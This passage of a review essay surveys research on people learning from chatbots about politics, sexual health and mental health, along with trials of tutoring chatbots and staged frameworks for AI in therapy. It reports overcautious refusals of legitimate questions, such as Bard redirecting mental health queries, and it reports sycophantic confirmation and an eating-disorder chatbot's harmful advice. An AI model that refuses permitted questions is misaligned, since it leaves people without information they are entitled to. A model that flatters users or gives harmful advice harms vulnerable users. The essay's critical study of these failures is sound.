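Some of the best evidence that people learn from chatbots concerns politics, which few people are ashamed to ask about. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised trials with 2,858 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19, researched two of these topics, and then rated all the statements again. In the first trial, some of the 1,147 participants used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and the others used a search engine.

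Researching with either a chatbot or search made people more inclined to believe true statements and less inclined to believe false ones. Research improved people's ability to tell the two apart by 0.26 on the study's scale, and the difference between chatbots and search was only 0.02. The margin of error on that difference ran from −0.09 to 0.13, so one method could still be moderately better than the other. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with about 20 for search users.

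In a further study of 1,711 people using GPT-4o, researchers instructed the model to support whatever some users already believed, and to argue for a randomly chosen position with others. Neither instruction changed how much people learned. This is surprising because in the number puzzle experiment, a chatbot that confirmed people's guesses kept most of them from finding the rule. But the puzzle required people to discover something by testing their own ideas, while the political trials let them look up facts that the model probably knew. Sycophancy may do less damage when people ask factual questions than when they ask for a verdict on their own theories.

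People rated the statements soon after their research, so the trials don't measure what they remembered a month later. The models are also old, and most could not search the web. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* cautions that models are becoming more persuasive, so newer ones might affect people differently.

Two American experiments had similar results. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, Google or no aid to answer questions about crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no aid and about as much as Google users, but they understood what they had read better than Google users did. That advantage could matter for someone trying to make sense of a diagnosis.

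A chatbot may help most by making it easier to start learning. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), people who tried a chatbot that gives voting advice appreciated not having to know political jargon beforehand. When asked whether they understood politics better afterward, their median answer was 5 out of 7. Daily chatbot users had more than twice the odds of reporting a larger gain than people who rarely or never used one, but this may be because people who like chatbots rate them more generously. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) studied conversations about politics and concluded that the learner's engagement and self-confidence matter more than the model's explanations. If so, the woman in the example learned partly because she kept asking.

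### Sexual health

Researchers have measured knowledge less often on subjects people avoid. *Interactive Conversational Agents for Perinatal Health* reviewed twelve studies of chatbots for pregnancy and the time around it. Six assessed whether the chatbot was easy to use, and only two assessed whether users knew more afterwards.

*Chatbots as frontline educators in sexual reproductive health rights* (Uzoma, Chukwuedo and colleagues, 2026) found promising early results for sexual health more broadly, but few rigorous trials. Young adults in Kenya felt more confident discussing contraception and their sexual feelings after using a chatbot designed to talk positively about sex. In a different pilot, 425 people sent a chatbot 1,749 questions over nine months, and about 10% of them later booked a clinic appointment.

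The bookings are encouraging because a clinic can examine someone and correct a misunderstanding. But the pilot had no randomised comparison group, and some of these people may have been planning to go anyway. People can also be confident without being correct. A young man who confidently tells his girlfriend something false about contraception is worse off than one who admits he isn't sure.

Better studies are possible. *The impact of implementation of sex education in schools* describes a trial that randomly assigned groups of students to an online sex education course that didn't rely on a chatbot. The course raised their knowledge scores by 4.28 points at first and 2.36 points in the longer term, so a little over half the gain lasted. A chatbot trial could use the same kind of delayed test.

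#### How accurate the answers are

Recent models answer standard questions about sexually transmitted infections very well. In *Toward safer digital sexual health communication*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, each of 30 questions twice. Two specialists rated the 180 replies without knowing which model had written them. On a five-point scale, the median accuracy score was 5 for GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 and 4.88 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. All three had a median safety score of 5.

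The replies were much harder to read than patient information should be. Guidelines recommend text that an American sixth-grader, aged about 11 or 12, could read. By a standard formula, GPT-5.4's typical reply required a university education, and the other two models' replies required a reading level near the end of secondary school. The specialists also judged GPT-5.4's language slightly more stigmatising than the other models', and someone nervous about asking about herpes may notice the tone before the facts.

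A real user can ask a chatbot for a simpler version, as the woman in the example did. This is one of a chatbot's main advantages over a leaflet, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it because they allowed no follow-up questions. The questions were also in grammatical English, which makes the models look better than they would in real use, because frightened people write in fragments and leave things out.

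Clinics can improve a chatbot by giving it better instructions. The Melbourne Sexual Health Centre wrote instructions for the chatbot described in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for providing sexual health information*. Uzoma and colleagues report that the chatbot answered real clinical questions more accurately than the underlying model and more often included the necessary information. It still made occasional mistakes, so they recommend human oversight.

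### Refusals, errors and languages

A chatbot that refuses a legitimate question can leave someone with nowhere else to ask. Google's early chatbot Bard had a policy of advising people who asked about mental health to consult a professional. This may have protected some users, but reviewers rated its answers lower for quality. A man who takes drugs at weekends may want to know whether they are dangerous with his blood pressure tablets. If he has already decided not to tell his doctor about the drugs, advice to see a doctor is little use to him, and he may well take both without knowing the answer.

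Women interviewed for *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) worried that chatbots would censor information about abortion and contraception in some states. The study does not document how often this happens, but the fear alone can do some harm if it leads people to distrust a correct answer or not to ask.

Incomplete answers are harder to notice than refusals. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* warns that an accurate reply about reproductive choices can still steer a patient by leaving out relevant options. A woman who has never heard of the coil won't notice that a list of contraceptives omits it. Readers may also not notice that an answer relies on another country's rules. One question in the infection study was whether teenagers can get tested without their parents knowing. The specialists judged the answers by American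 law and practice, so a reply given full marks could mislead a teenager in another country.

#### Fourteen thousand questions in Nepal

The largest test of answers to real questions about sexual health took place in Nepal, where stigma and myths keep many people from getting information. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries*, Sharma, Khadka and colleagues (2026) had experts assess more than 14,000 answers from GPT-3.5. The experts judged 62.1% of the answers accurate, but only 35.1% "proper", meaning accurate and also complete, relevant, safe, respectful, not too long and in the right language. They considered 98 answers, fewer than 1%, potentially unsafe.

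The main fault was incompleteness, which affected 74% of answers. The researchers caused some of this by limiting the length of replies, about 65% of which stopped mid-sentence. The conversations date from late 2023 and early 2024, so the figures can't be used to judge current models.

The findings about language may be less outdated. About 84% of questions were in Nepali but only 73.5% of answers were, and some answers mixed Nepali with English or Hindi. When the researchers later put 100 of the questions to GPT-4, it answered 50 accurately, compared with 26 for GPT-3.5. Of GPT-4's 21 plainly inaccurate answers, 17 were in Nepali written with Latin letters, which is how many of the participants typed. The quality of an answer could therefore depend on the alphabet, and a beginner had no way to know this. Newer models are probably much better at Nepali, but good scores in English are not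 enough to show it.

The 14,000 questions that participants asked the chatbot may not include the ones they were most afraid to ask. They used it at group workshops, where the person next to them could see the screen, and Sharma and colleagues suspect that some of them held back. Menstruation was the most common subject and sexual violence the least common.

### Learning about mental health and rehearsing conversations

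Psychoeducation, which teaches people about a condition and how to cope with it, is one of the few uses of chatbots that even critics of AI therapy tend to accept. *Warning AI chatbots will soon dominate psychotherapy*, for example, calls chatbots "great at psychoeducation". Someone who has just had a first panic attack may be relieved to learn that a pounding heart and tingling hands are typical symptoms, though a doctor should still rule out other causes.

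There is less evidence that people retain such lessons. *The Emerging Roles of AI in Self-Directed Stress Management*, a review of AI tools for stress, found four studies in which the tools taught users about stress and how to handle it. In one of them, people described feeling heard and supported, but this doesn't show what they had learned. Better evidence comes from women who used Mindsurf and were still doing its breathing exercises months later, though the app also taught them in other ways.

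Chatbots can also help people prepare to talk to someone else. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, found Reddit users who rehearsed difficult conversations with a chatbot. *Perceived Support Is Not Psychological Change* considers chatbots suited to helping people put feelings into words and practise skills, but not to replacing psychotherapy. Unlike other confiding, rehearsal is useful only if the person then has the real conversation.

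Two experiments come close to testing this. One, *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 258 people to either one session with a relationship chatbot or a writing task about seeing a conflict differently. It found improvements on 13 of 14 measures, including relationship satisfaction and communication, but improvement alone doesn't show that the chatbot was better than the writing task.

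In *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023), people arguing about politics online had better conversations when an assistant suggested rewordings of their messages, which they could send, edit or ignore. But they had this help during the argument, and someone telling his father that he is gay will probably have to do it without an assistant.

### When help gets in the way of learning

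A field experiment in a Turkish high school shows how large the gap can be between performing well with help and learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) studied about 1,000 students. Some practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4, some with a version designed to give hints but not answers, and some with no chatbot. All later took a test without help.

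KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without one, and those whose chatbot gave hints solved 127% more. But on the test, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had practised alone, because they had relied on it too heavily. Students who had received hints scored about the same as those who had practised without a chatbot.

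Newer work raises the same concern, including *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), whose title gives its conclusion.

The lesson applies more to embarrassing subjects that involve a skill, as mathematics does, than to those where someone only needs a fact. A man who wants to know how soon after sex an HIV test is reliable can look it up and book the test without memorising the answer. But calming yourself during a panic attack, refusing a drink and telling a partner what you don't like in bed are skills. Someone who asks a chatbot what to do in every panic attack may get through each one and still not know what to do when the chatbot is unavailable.

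A chatbot can teach better if it asks learners to try first. It could ask them to explain in their own words what happens in a panic attack, correct their explanation, and ask again the next day. This is slower and less comfortable than getting a ready answer, and users may not choose it. People who study a subject in secret also don't have the exams that show school pupils what they haven't understood.

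### How far the case for learning goes

Adults don't normally have to justify wanting to know something. A library will lend a book on addiction or sexual technique without asking why, and a chatbot that refuses the same information treats its user as a suspect or a child. This is a strong argument against refusing, but the answer may still be wrong, incomplete or hard to understand. The argument also applies less directly to teenagers, although they may need accurate information about sex more than anyone.

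Defenders of chatbots also argue that the alternatives are poor, and that even an imperfect chatbot could give better information than a teenager's friends. In one survey of 4,978 young adults, 38.9% had relied mainly on friends for their sex education and only 19.1% on school. Those who had relied on friends had the highest rate of sexually transmitted infections, at 11.7%, compared with 6.8% for those taught at school.

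In the same survey, people who had learned mainly from the internet had an infection rate of 11.3%, almost as high as those who had learned from friends. Many other differences between the groups could explain these rates, but easy access to information evidently didn't guarantee a good result, which is why low standards are risky. Most people who can open a chatbot can also open a search engine or a health service's website, so those are fairer comparisons than no information. In the British political trials, chatbots did about as well as search, which is respectable, but people could have got the same result without a chatbot.

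The best reason to accept more risk in teaching than in counselling is probably that a learner can check facts, whereas someone in the middle of a crisis often can't. That reason holds only if learners do check, and participants in the study of American women often made health decisions based solely on what a chatbot had told them. People who turned to a chatbot because they were ashamed to ask a human are also unlikely to ask a human for a second opinion. They could still check a health website without telling anyone, and a chatbot could refer them to one each time.

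Short lessons may help people learn when to be careful with chatbots. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, tested such lessons on 592 Australian adults without a university education. After an animation, people rated their intention to ask ChatGPT higher-risk health questions at 2.42 out of 5, compared with 2.69 after a set of still images. The difference is small and reflects what people said they would do, not their observed behaviour.

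#### Factual questions that may be pleas for help

Someone who asks what happens to a person's debts when they die may be an executor, a law student or a man who thinks his family would be better off without him. Suppose 1,000 people ask this and ten of them are thinking of suicide. If the chatbot refuses to answer, it fails the other 990, many of them recently bereaved, and does nothing to help the ten. If it answers and adds a sentence asking whether the person is worried about their own situation, the 990 lose a few seconds and the ten get a chance to talk about their suicidal thoughts.

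These numbers are invented, and the balance changes when the information could help someone hurt themselves. It also changes if the man wrote an hour earlier that he couldn't go on, and Transluce's simulated conversations suggest that chatbots still miss such connections. So a chatbot can't rely only on a question's wording to distinguish teaching from counselling. It also has to recognise distress well enough to stop a lesson when necessary.

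### Starting with psychoeducation

In *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare*, Stade, Stirman and colleagues (2024) proposed developing AI for mental health care cautiously and in stages. Stanford HAI compares their three stages to the development of self-driving cars. In the first stage, AI only assists with simple, concrete tasks. Varadarajan and colleagues summarise the approach as starting with tasks such as psychoeducation and moving slowly towards harder ones such as planning treatment, with unsupervised care a distant and risky possibility.

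*AI Agents Are Coming* (Schuster, Plessen and colleagues, 2026) argues that therapy differs too much from driving for the comparison to work, and proposes five levels of its own.

| Level | What the system can do | What humans do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Knowledge | Explain conditions and answer exam-style questions | Provide all therapy |
| 2. Elementary | Use single techniques well within one session | Plan the treatment and oversee the tool |
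| 3. Integration | Follow a patient coherently over weeks | Supervise continuously |
| 4. Saturation | Perform most of a therapist's work over months | Step in occasionally, for example in a crisis |
| 5. Mastery | Treat almost any patient from start to finish | Nothing, in theory |

Schuster and colleagues call the fifth level purely hypothetical with current technology. They also warn that a system at the fourth or fifth level could perform a therapist's tasks without improving patients' health as much as a therapist would.

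Professionals mostly favour a cautious start. In *Practitioner Perspectives on the Uses of Generative AI Chatbots*, mental health practitioners were more willing to recommend chatbots for stress, poor sleep or life changes than for trauma or suicidal intent. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, the American Psychological Association advises against relying on generative AI for treatment and considers teenagers, isolated people and those with a diagnosis most at risk.

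These schemes start with psychoeducation because it is the easiest task, but it can still do harm. *Insights from fifteen years of real-world development, testing and implementation* describes Tessa, an eating disorder chatbot that its operators had to withdraw after it gave harmful advice. General facts about food that are harmless to most readers can be dangerous to someone with anorexia. A careful first stage would therefore test how different people use the information, as well as whether it is correct.

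People are already using chatbots for psychological support without waiting for the stages. In a survey of 2,000 Ukrainians that Schuster and colleagues cite, 2.8% had turned to a language model for this purpose, not far below the 3.9% who had consulted a psychologist or psychiatrist. Clinicians have no say in when a frightened person uses a chatbot at home, even if they can decide when a hospital adopts one.

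Medical Economics' *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots* (2026) describes the American Medical Association's proposal that federal regulators review chatbots whose output functions as clinical care, but not those that give general information. Basing review on what a chatbot does instead of how a company markets it is sensible. Applying this distinction to a general-purpose chatbot would be difficult, because a user can ask what happens when a heavy drinker stops drinking and, two messages later, describe their own shaking hands.
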